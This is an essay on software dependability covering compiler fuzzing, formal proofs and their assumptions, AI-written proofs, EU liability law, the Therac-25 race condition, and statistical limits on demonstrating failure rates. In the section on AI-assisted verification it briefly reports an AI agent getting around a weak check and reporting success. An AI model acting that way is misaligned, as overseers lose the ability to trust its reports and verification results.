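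In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues published tests of CompCert and other C compilers using Csmith, a fuzzer that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If two compiled versions of the same program gave different answers, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

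Testing found errors in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. It found no mistranslations in the proved part after about six years of processor time. CompCert is smaller than its main rivals and makes fewer optimisations, so we would expect it to have fewer bugs anyway. But its small size doesn't explain why all the bugs found were outside the proved part.

### Where a proof stops

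A proof holds only under its assumptions. The lift program could be proved correct if its specification wrongly ruled out loads above 2,550 kg. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct, and it did not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. If those assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or get stuck in an endless loop.

In a 2017 study, Fonseca and colleagues looked for defects that machine-checked proofs had missed in three distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Using ordinary review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the distributed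 protocols that the proofs covered.

The proofs apparently worked in all three systems, and most of the remaining defects were at the boundary between what had been proved and what had not. A team that has finished a proof would do well to spend the next week testing the assumptions behind it.

### AI-written code and AI-assisted proof

Until recently, proofs took too much work for anything but small, stable programs. Donaldson thinks the AI models of late 2025 began to change this. Proofs are hard to write but easy to check. A model may waste time on wrong proofs, but a working proof checker will reject them. Models are also becoming good at repairing proofs after a program changes, work that had taken the seL4 team a person-year.

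Software verification in 2026 is on a far larger scale than anything people did by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote more than three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how other agents produced most of a 1.6-million-line development for verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system.

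Line counts are a poor measure of what a proof establishes, since machine-written proofs may be longer than necessary. The change in who can do the work may matter more. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf coding agent wrote complete proofs and got better results than systems built for the purpose.

A proof checker cannot check whether the specification itself is right, so specifications now need more care. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI agents wrote and proved. The agents produced an encoder that was correct for only one of its settings. They also mixed up the order of values in a key-generation routine, which still passed every proof. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Even so, the paper estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen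 by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, which would make proof affordable for many programs that currently rely on testing.

AI also increases the number of defects introduced, because it produces so much code. Suppose it lets a team write three times as much code, with the same number of defects per line. The team now introduces 3,000 defects instead of 1,000, and all four stages of the earlier example leave 150, whereas the original program had only 100 left after three stages. Whether AI makes software more dependable will depend on whether teams use it as heavily for checking code as for writing it.

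### What the newly found flaws imply

AI systems now find security flaws in old code quickly and in large numbers. While writing proofs for libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software with random inputs, Anthropic found bugs that had gone undetected for years despite this testing.

Such discoveries weaken the claim that defects in mature software are impossible to find, since all the information needed to find them was in the code. They are good evidence that a tireless expert with unlimited time could have found many of the defects. They are weaker evidence that a competent team with an ordinary budget could have, because the tools that made the search easy did not exist when people wrote most of the code. It is also unclear what share of all defects could have been found, since nobody knows how many remain.

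Counts of security flaws are also a poor measure of safety failures. An attacker will hunt for the one input in a billion that triggers a flaw, but that input may never arrive in ordinary use. Many of these flaws are in software that could not hurt anyone. Conversely, a search for memory errors would not have found the defect that contributed to the Warsaw accident or the one behind the 737 MAX crashes, because both were in the requirements.

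### Who decides what effort is adequate

In civil aviation, DO-178C largely determines in advance how much development work software needs. Engineers assign each piece of software a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives for planning, development and checking. Level D has 26, and level E has none. Daniels and Tudor point out that the standard warns against treating a level as a failure rate, so reaching level A shows that a team did certain work, but not how often the software will fail.

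*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* criticises this approach. Its main example is a test-coverage rule in DO-178B, the standard's previous edition, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The article calls the rule extremely costly and its benefits unproven. It recommends instead that developers name the few properties that matter most, such as that a radiotherapy patient never receives an excessive dose, and produce an argument that an independent auditor can check. In 2001, a radiotherapy machine that the US Food and Drug Administration had certified gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses.

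Daniels and Tudor defend the standard by pointing to the good service record of airliner software. That record is evidence for the whole aviation safety system, including its training and investigators, so it is hard to say how much credit any one rule deserves. The two approaches are compatible, since a regulator could ask for the direct argument and still require a minimum amount of testing in case the argument is wrong.

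Courts usually consider the question after someone is hurt. The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Some older accounts give the cut-off as 9 December, the date in the original text before the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.

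Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, so a company that did everything its industry expected can still be liable. The recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

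A court must presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, so a manufacturer who calls the accident a "glitch" may be helping the claimant. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but they could decide a case like the dispute over Toyota's throttle, where a flipped bit would have left no trace.

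The directive does allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The manufacturer has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This is much harder to prove than reasonable effort, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what a typical company would have looked for. The lift manufacturer's defence would fail, since testing could have revealed the defect. Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence, and may add new ones for specific product categories if the public interest justifies them.

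For software, the state of knowledge relevant to the defence includes what becomes known after the sale, while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send out updates has that control. A defect that no known method could have revealed at launch may become discoverable a few years later, when a better tool appears. A manufacturer that never runs the new tool on its old code would then find the defence difficult to use.

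## Why defective software fails only some of the time

A defect causes a failure only if the program runs the faulty code, the code produces a wrong value, and that value affects what the system does. The undersized variable in the hospital lift is there on every trip, but the lift misbehaves on very few of them.

The lift runs the faulty line each time the doors close, but the line stores a wrong value only for very heavy loads. Even then, the wrong value may be over the limit, as it is for a 5,000 kg load, so the lift correctly does not move.

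An error can also reach the output indirectly. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that computes one wrong internal value, uses it to compute a second, and then overwrites the first. By the time the second value affects the output, nothing in memory points to the faulty line. An engineer who examines the machine afterwards may find nothing wrong and conclude that the failure was a glitch.

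### Repeatable and elusive defects

A repeatable defect causes a failure every time the software receives the same known inputs. Engineers call it a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom. The lift's defect is repeatable because a load of 2,600 kg will always trigger it.

An elusive defect, or Mandelbug, is hard to reproduce. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System*, list reasons why. The failure may come long after the error, or depend on the state of the rest of the computer or on the timing or order of the inputs. Some people use "Heisenbug" for any elusive defect, while others reserve it for one that changes or disappears when someone tries to observe it.

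Some elusive defects make a system more likely to fail the longer it runs, a problem engineers call software aging. Suppose the lift's program reserves 2 kilobytes of memory on each trip and never releases it. With 64 megabytes to spare and 400 trips a day, the program will run out of memory after 32,000 trips, or 80 days. A tester who runs it for a week will see no failure, and neither will a hospital that restarts the computer every month.

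Weiss and colleagues give an example from the 1991 Gulf War. A rounding error in the control computer of a Patriot missile battery grew the longer the computer ran, until the battery could no longer correctly calculate the paths of incoming missiles. It failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers.

The boundary between repeatable and elusive defects is blurred, partly because an elusive defect can become repeatable once engineers work out the conditions that trigger it. The Patriot's defect counts as elusive because it involved aging, but anyone who knew about it could have reproduced it by leaving the computer on for long enough. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, complains that the definitions cause confusion.

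### An unlucky order of events

Many elusive defects are race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks gets to some shared data first. Suppose the lift's computer runs two tasks by switching rapidly between them. The motor task starts the motor if the doors are closed. The door task opens the doors when someone presses a button, provided that the motor is off. Each rule is sensible, but the following order of events is dangerous:

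1. The motor task checks the doors and finds them closed.
2. Before it can start the motor, the computer switches to the door task.
3. A porter has just pressed the button. The door task finds the motor off and opens the doors.
4. The computer switches back to the motor task, which has already made its check. It starts the motor with the doors open.

Suppose the gap between the check and the start lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, and the porter presses the button at a random moment in the ten seconds before the motor starts. The chance that the press falls in the gap is 0.0001 / 10, or one in 100,000. If porters press the button during those ten seconds 40 times a day, the lift will move with its doors open about once every seven years.

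Looking for the defect can hide it. The simplest way to see what a program is doing is to make it print messages as it runs, but Weiss and colleagues note that each message can take several milliseconds, far longer than the gap in the lift's software. The messages change when the tasks run, so the tasks may no longer run in the order that causes the failure. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017) recommends using this effect to find races by adding a delay where one seems likely. If a programmer makes the motor task wait one second between the check and the start, about one press in ten will cause the failure, and an afternoon of testing will expose it.

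### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files.

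The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it made X-rays by firing a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength while the turntable was set for electrons, no filter protected the patient.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which a single programmer had written over several years, partly from older code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, but did not justify the figure.

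AECL repeatedly denied that the machine could overdose anyone. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. The company's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a faulty switch. It changed the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was unsure of the cause. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to install an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a third injury, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons an overdose was impossible.

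On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed Return through the other fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading far too low. The hospital had no document that explained the message. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died of the overdose five months later.

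Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, so the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they got Malfunction 54 to appear, and found that it depended on how fast they edited the form. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him about the speed, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine. Within two days of the second accident, the company had measured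 a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

Leveson and Turner base their explanation of the defect on AECL's description, which leaves some questions open. When the operator finished the form, one task loaded the beam settings for the chosen mode and then set a group of magnets in several steps, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits the whole time, but at the end of the first step it cleared the flag that enabled those checks. A separate task positioned the turntable using the latest version of the form. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons during the later steps, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed the correction, and the software seems not to have checked that the two settings matched.

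The Therac-20 had the same defect as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his machine blew fuses up to three times a week when new students were using it, and then worked normally for months. He traced the blown fuses to certain editing sequences. The students made more mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so how often the defect appeared depended on who was typing. The defect was lethal in the Therac-25, but in the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance because the hardware did not let the beam turn on.

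Hager knew that a failure had occurred and roughly which keys had preceded it, which made the defect much easier to find than it would have been for AECL before anyone had noticed it. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing, which he later clarified as 2,700 hours of use. Those hours might never have included someone correcting the mode at a practised operator's pace. But by the time of the Tyler accidents, AECL had already received several reports of similar injuries, and it treated its failure to reproduce them as evidence that the machine was safe.

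The missing interlock is harder to excuse, because AECL could have kept the kind of hardware the Therac-20 already had without knowing anything about race conditions. Leveson and Turner likewise think the particular coding error mattered less than the unsafe design as a whole. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but the agency and AECL were still exchanging drafts of a correction plan when a second Yakima patient received an overdose in January 1987. AECL's eventual redesign included hardware safeguards against software errors.

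### How common elusive defects are

Jim Gray, who worked for the computer maker Tandem, gave early evidence that defective software can run for a long time without failing. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), he analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of the company's systems. He excluded early problems with new products and some disc failures, which reduced the total from 166 failures to 107. Software caused about a quarter of those, or one failure in roughly 50 years of running a system. Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs. Failures were rare partly because Tandem designed its systems to carry on after a fault.

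Gray also looked at error logs from several dozen systems for one program, the spooler, which ran as a set of cooperating processes. When an error stopped one process, a partner retried the operation. Of the 132 software faults in the logs, only one recurred on the retry. Gray concluded that testing and months of use remove most repeatable defects from mature software, so most of the remaining ones are hard to reproduce.

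Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, found a very different proportion when they classified the faults that engineers had discovered in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. Weiss and colleagues report that 61.4% of the 520 faults were repeatable and 36.5% were elusive, and that only a small part of the elusive ones involved aging. Chillarege estimated that 20–40% of the defects that appeared while a commercial product was in use were elusive.

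The gap is probably mainly due to the studies counting different things. Gray counted events in a log, where one elusive defect could appear many times, whereas Grottke and colleagues counted each fault once. Gray also called a fault elusive if a second attempt worked, which is a looser test than studying how the fault arises. His figure is good evidence of how often a retry helped that one program, but it doesn't show that 99% of the defects left in released software are elusive. The later studies suggest about a third. Chillarege found that the elusive share seemed to fall as the product aged, which is the opposite of what Gray's explanation implies, though this was a single product.

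A high share of repeatable defects also means that many failures in service come from conditions that a tester could have set up but didn't. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared about 7,000 defects that escaped testing in open-source projects with the same number that developers caught before release. The escaped defects were concentrated in older, frequently changed code, and the code's history distinguished the two groups better than its structure did. The researchers inferred from the labels and wording of bug reports whether a defect had escaped, so some are probably in the wrong group. Still, the result suggests that years of use alone don't justify testing old code less.

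### Rare defects in large fleets

*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin 2005) summarises figures that Edward Adams published in 1984 on problems IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months) of operation. Customers could see such failures within six years only because so many machines were running the same software.

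The expected number of failures is the total running time divided by the average time between failures. For a defect that shows once in 5,000 machine-years,

10,000 machines × 1 year / 5,000 machine-years = 2 failures a year

A single machine that runs for 20 years has a 0.4% chance of showing the defect. Ten test machines that run for a year have a combined chance of 0.2%. Ten million cars, each driven for an hour a day, run for a total of about 417,000 years every year, so their maker should expect about 83 failures a year from the same defect. The calculation assumes that customers and testers use the machines in the same way, but the Chicago students showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

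A product can also contain many such defects. If it has 300, the fleet of 10,000 machines will fail about 600 times a year, but each defect will cause only about two of those failures. An engineer who handles a report of one such failure will probably be unable to reproduce it and may never see another like it. A company could therefore dismiss hundreds of reports as glitches even though each had a definite cause in the code.

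Adams's figures also weaken the case for installing every correction. Gray noted that for most bugs the chance of meeting them again is very slim, while changing working software is itself risky. He cited a Tandem study that recommended installing a fix early only if the bug was causing failures, and otherwise waiting for the next major release. But Tandem also found that known bugs caused a high percentage of failures on systems whose owners had not yet installed the available fixes. Waiting may be reasonable for the owner of one machine, but the manufacturer of a safety-critical product has to consider the whole fleet, where a fatal defect that no single owner is likely to meet may still kill two people a year.

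### What rules and proofs can exclude

An elusive defect is still a systematic fault, and the Entropic Thoughts essay notes that the Therac-25's race condition was "consistently reproducible". But *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016) notes that ordinary testing is a poor way to find such defects. Programmers can prevent some of them with rules about how tasks share data. In the lift, they could require a task to hold a lock, which only one task can hold at a time, whenever it checks or changes the doors or the motor. The door task would then have to wait while the motor task checked the doors and started the motor. When its turn came, it would find the motor running and leave the doors shut. This makes the dangerous order impossible, provided that every task follows the rule. Locks can also cause problems, for example when two tasks each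 wait for a lock that the other holds.

Locks alone would probably not have saved the Tyler patients. The Therac-25 lacked proper protection for its shared data, but even with perfect locks, the first task would have stopped checking for edits too early and kept the old beam settings. The designers needed a rule about the machine itself: the beam never comes on unless its strength matches the turntable's position. They could then have tried to prove that the program follows this rule for every possible order of events, including ones that no tester would think of. The proof would have failed at the edit that the program missed.

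Ladkin argues that mathematical development methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of errors. He cites the company Praxis, which recorded 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines in a smart card project of about 100,000 lines, or roughly four defects. At the time, up to one per 1,000 lines, or about 100 in a project of that size, counted as good practice. These counts include only defects somebody noticed, so they are weaker evidence about elusive defects than about repeatable ones.

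Testers can also improve their chances of finding elusive defects by varying more than the obvious inputs. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found that elusive defects are triggered by a combination of more factors than repeatable ones. Weiss and colleagues put the difference at about one extra, indirect factor on average. Tests that systematically combine factors can find these defects, but only if they include the indirect factor. For the Therac-25, that factor was typing speed, so a tester who tried every combination of mode, energy and dose but always typed slowly would have missed the defect.

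## Whether software can be given a failure rate

The race condition in the hospital lift would start the motor with the doors open about once every seven years. To the hospital, this looks much like the failure of a part that wears out, and engineers give such parts a failure rate. They use these rates to estimate how often a whole aircraft or reactor will fail, so they would like a rate for the software too. The standards disagree about whether software can be given one. IEC 61508 recommends random tests to estimate how likely software is to fail. DO-178C gives no method for predicting a rate, on the grounds that the methods available when it was written could not be trusted.

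### The 2022 exchange

Daniels and Tudor argue that a method engineers borrowed from hardware does not suit software. The method treats each run of a program like the toss of a biased coin. A run either succeeds or fails, and the chance of failure is the same every time, regardless of earlier runs. They accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but think there is usually no constant chance of failure.

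Their simplest example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter wraps around to zero and the output is wrong. The chance of failure is zero on each of the first 65,535 runs and one on the next. A tester who had recorded all those successes would have been very confident in the program just before it failed.

Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours from many copies. If a million copies each run for an hour, they provide a million hours of experience but no evidence about the second hour. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin model may suit a simple interlock that keeps nothing in memory.

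The argument for giving software a failure rate is that its inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows when one will trigger a defect. The argument doesn't depend on software wearing out, which nobody in this dispute believes it does. Daniels and Tudor quote the argument from a 2016 paper by Ladkin and the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had made much the same point in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They wrote that a program is either correct or incorrect, but that it receives inputs from its surroundings at random, so its errors appear at random too.

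The lift wrongly moves whenever the load is between 2,560 and 4,560 kg. Suppose that porters bring such a load on one trip in 20,000 at one hospital, and on one trip in 500 at another with more scanners. The same program has a failure probability of 0.00005 per trip at the first hospital and 0.002 at the second. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with its operational profile, which is the inputs and conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. If the profile changes, the old rate no longer applies. Daniels and Tudor give the example of Ariane 5, which reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket but flew differently.

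Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini replied within months in *Letter to the Editor* (2022). They called the leap-day test a textbook mistake, because tests of a program that depends on the date have to sample all the dates on which people will use it. They agreed that the coin model is sometimes wrong, and pointed to a large literature of models that let the chance of failure vary. They had also explained in 1997 how to test programs that keep something in memory. One simple approach is to count everything between two restarts as a single trial. If the hospital restarts the lift's computer every night, a counter that wraps around after 65,536 trips will never reach that number.

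This reply works for any condition that a tester thinks to sample. But Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very hard to list everything in a program's surroundings that could affect it. For the Therac-25, the list would have had to include typing speed. A richer model doesn't help with a condition that nobody has listed.

### Whether software can malfunction at all

Some philosophers doubt that software can malfunction, let alone at a certain rate. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways a manufactured thing can go wrong. It "dysfunctions" if it doesn't do its job, like a screwdriver with a worn tip. It "misfunctions" if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like an oven that damages the kitchen floor.

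Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, and that what people call a software malfunction is a design error. We can tell that a screwdriver dysfunctions by comparing it with others of the same design, but all copies of a program behave alike on sound hardware, so no copy can be worse than the rest. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote code that adds them, the program adds correctly and the mistake is in its design. A program can misfunction if it does its job but has an unwanted side effect, though only by comparison with another program that does the same job without that effect.

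De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this view depends on two false assumptions, that programmers completely control what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes are involved in creating and running it. The first point is weak, since a design error that nobody can find is still a design error. The second is better, because when two programs that each work alone interfere with each other, there may be no single design to blame.

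A program can have a failure rate whichever side is right. The program that adds when it should multiply still gives the right answer for 2 and 2. If its users enter random pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, it will be right on average once in 100 attempts, so its failure probability is 99%. If they only enter 2 and 2, its failure probability is zero, even though the design error is the same.

### How many clean tests are enough

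Suppose that the coin model holds, and that a program fails with probability p each time it has to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The program passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true failure probability is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a program as bad as p would rarely achieve it:

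(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the testers need about 4.6/p failure-free demands. For 95% they need about 3/p. The same formula works for continuous operation if p is the chance of failure in an hour and n is the number of hours.

Applied blindly to the leap-day program, the calculation would turn 35,040 hours without a failure into a failure probability below 4.6/35,040 per hour, or about one in 7,600. The true probability is about five times higher. A full cycle of leap years has 1,461 days and the program fails on one of them, so an hour picked at random from the cycle has a one in 1,461 chance of falling on that day. The estimate is too low because the test covered every day of the cycle except the one on which the program fails.

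If the testers had set the program's clock to random dates from the whole four-year cycle, as Littlewood and Strigini would have wanted, they would have needed about 6,700 tests (4.6 × 1,461) for a 99% chance of testing 29 February. A tester who suspects a problem with leap years can choose that date and needs only one test.

### Sizewell B

At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, a software-based protection system has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini note that its required probability of failure on demand was only one in 1,000, because the plant had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. With p = 0.001, the rule calls for about 4,600 demands without a failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that testers ran the final version through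 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim at 99% confidence.

Reactor protection suits the coin model unusually well. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that engineers can identify the events that require a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and how often each occurs, so the simulated demands can match the real mix. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so it starts every demand in the same state. Testers can easily tell whether it passed, because it should shut the reactor down every time. The British nuclear industry still uses this kind of random testing. Slides by EDF Energy (2024) list it as one way to build confidence in a device, beyond assessing how the manufacturer developed it.

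Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that if a system fails a demand during the test, fixing the defect and running the same test again can be too lenient. A program that fails on one demand in 1,000 would pass a test of 4,603 demands about once in 100 attempts, so a developer who kept repeating the test would eventually pass even without fixing the defect.

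They calculate that a failure on the 1,000th demand should lengthen the next test to 5,635 failure-free demands, because an early failure suggests that the whole program is less reliable. If the failure comes on the last demand, the next test can be shortened to 2,033, since the long failure-free run before it still counts as evidence of reliability. These figures assume that the repair did not add a new defect.

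Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating a system that passes as if its failure probability were known to be one in 1,000. There is still a 1% doubt that the true figure is higher, and the test does not show how much higher it could be.

### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical systems on an airliner, regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extravagant than it sounds. It amounts to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. (The calculation implies about 3,300 flying hours per aircraft each year, or 100 million hours in all.)

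But the testing rule then requires 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. A hundred test computers would still need more than 5,000 years, and any change to the program could mean starting again. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can prove about self-driving cars.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this and found none that would work for flight control. Faster testing helps only if a system receives inputs rarely. They calculated that a system with one input a day could be tested to a similar target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Reactor emergencies are also rare, so the Sizewell B testers could simulate more of them in a reasonable time than the reactor will ever have. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests can hardly run faster than real flight.

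Reliability growth models estimate a program's current failure rate from how quickly it has improved as developers removed defects. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 corrections. But each remaining defect would cause failures less often than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

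Running several separately written versions of a program does not make it easier to prove its failure rate. Engineers could multiply the versions' failure rates together if they knew the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli show that establishing this to the required level would take as much testing as testing a single version.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a different kind of statistics, which starts with what an observer believes and updates it with each clean hour. If the observer starts with no information, the chance that a program lasts another t hours after t₀ clean ones is

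t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another billion is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the program will last a billion hours must have been almost as confident before it.

Computers have since become much faster, so simulating very long tests is now feasible for some systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, for all software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

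Proof is another way to justify a low failure probability, because it can support the claim that a program has no dangerous defect. If engineers are justifiably 90% sure of this, the chance of any dangerous software failure in the life of the fleet is at most 10%, however many hours the aircraft fly. This is about what the billion-hour target allows. But if the program does have a dangerous defect, it may fail often.

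It is also unclear where the 90% would come from. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The 2017 search for bugs in three verified distributed systems provides the kind of evidence they wanted, but three systems are too few to estimate a percentage.

For now, the safest course is to design the larger system so that no program needs such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Sizewell B's protection systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. If the software fails once in 1,000 demands and the secondary system fails independently of it, the secondary system must fail no more than once in 10,000. A simple hard-wired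 device can more plausibly achieve this than a second large program.

### The airliner record

Daniels and Tudor defend DO-178 by citing its service record, which they consider a better reason for trust than a statistical test. Developers had been following DO-178B and its successor for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. Yet nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178 software that failed to carry out its requirements.

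They acknowledge that some accidents involved software that carried out unsafe requirements. Besides Warsaw and the 737 MAX, they mention an Airbus A320 that ran off a runway in São Paulo in 2007. The pilot had moved only one of the two thrust levers to reverse, but the requirements allowed the software to deploy devices that slow the aircraft only when both levers were at idle or reverse.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, made in a "rather hand-waving manner". To complete the argument, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems met the billion-hour target and that they did so because they followed the standard.

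If all 27,000 jets had flown 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they would have flown about 2.7 billion hours. This is an overestimate, because the fleet used to be smaller and not every aircraft had software developed to this standard. With no failures in that time, the testing rule gives a rough upper limit of 1.7 failures per billion hours (4.6 / 2.7) at 99% confidence. That limit covers all the critical software on board combined, so the average system has probably met its target.

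But averages can hide a bad system. One system on the 737 MAX caused two crashes within five months, while the average for all airliners hardly changed. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type would fly only about 100 million hours in 30 years. If a particular system never failed in that time, the record would support only the claim that it fails no more than 46 times in a billion hours.

The record is an even weaker guide to the next aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If 20 aircraft types had all met the target, the next would have a 21/22 chance of meeting it, or about 95%. That is a good reason to use the method again, but it leaves about a 5% chance that the new type misses the target.

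Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate the billion-hour target before an aircraft enters service. Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument about the value of DO-178's record, because anyone who trusts the standard on that basis is comparing accidents with hours flown, even if they use no formula. They also worry that a general distrust of statistics will let the makers of less demanding systems skip tests that could give a useful number. Sizewell B's operator, for example, could use such tests rather than just point to good practice.

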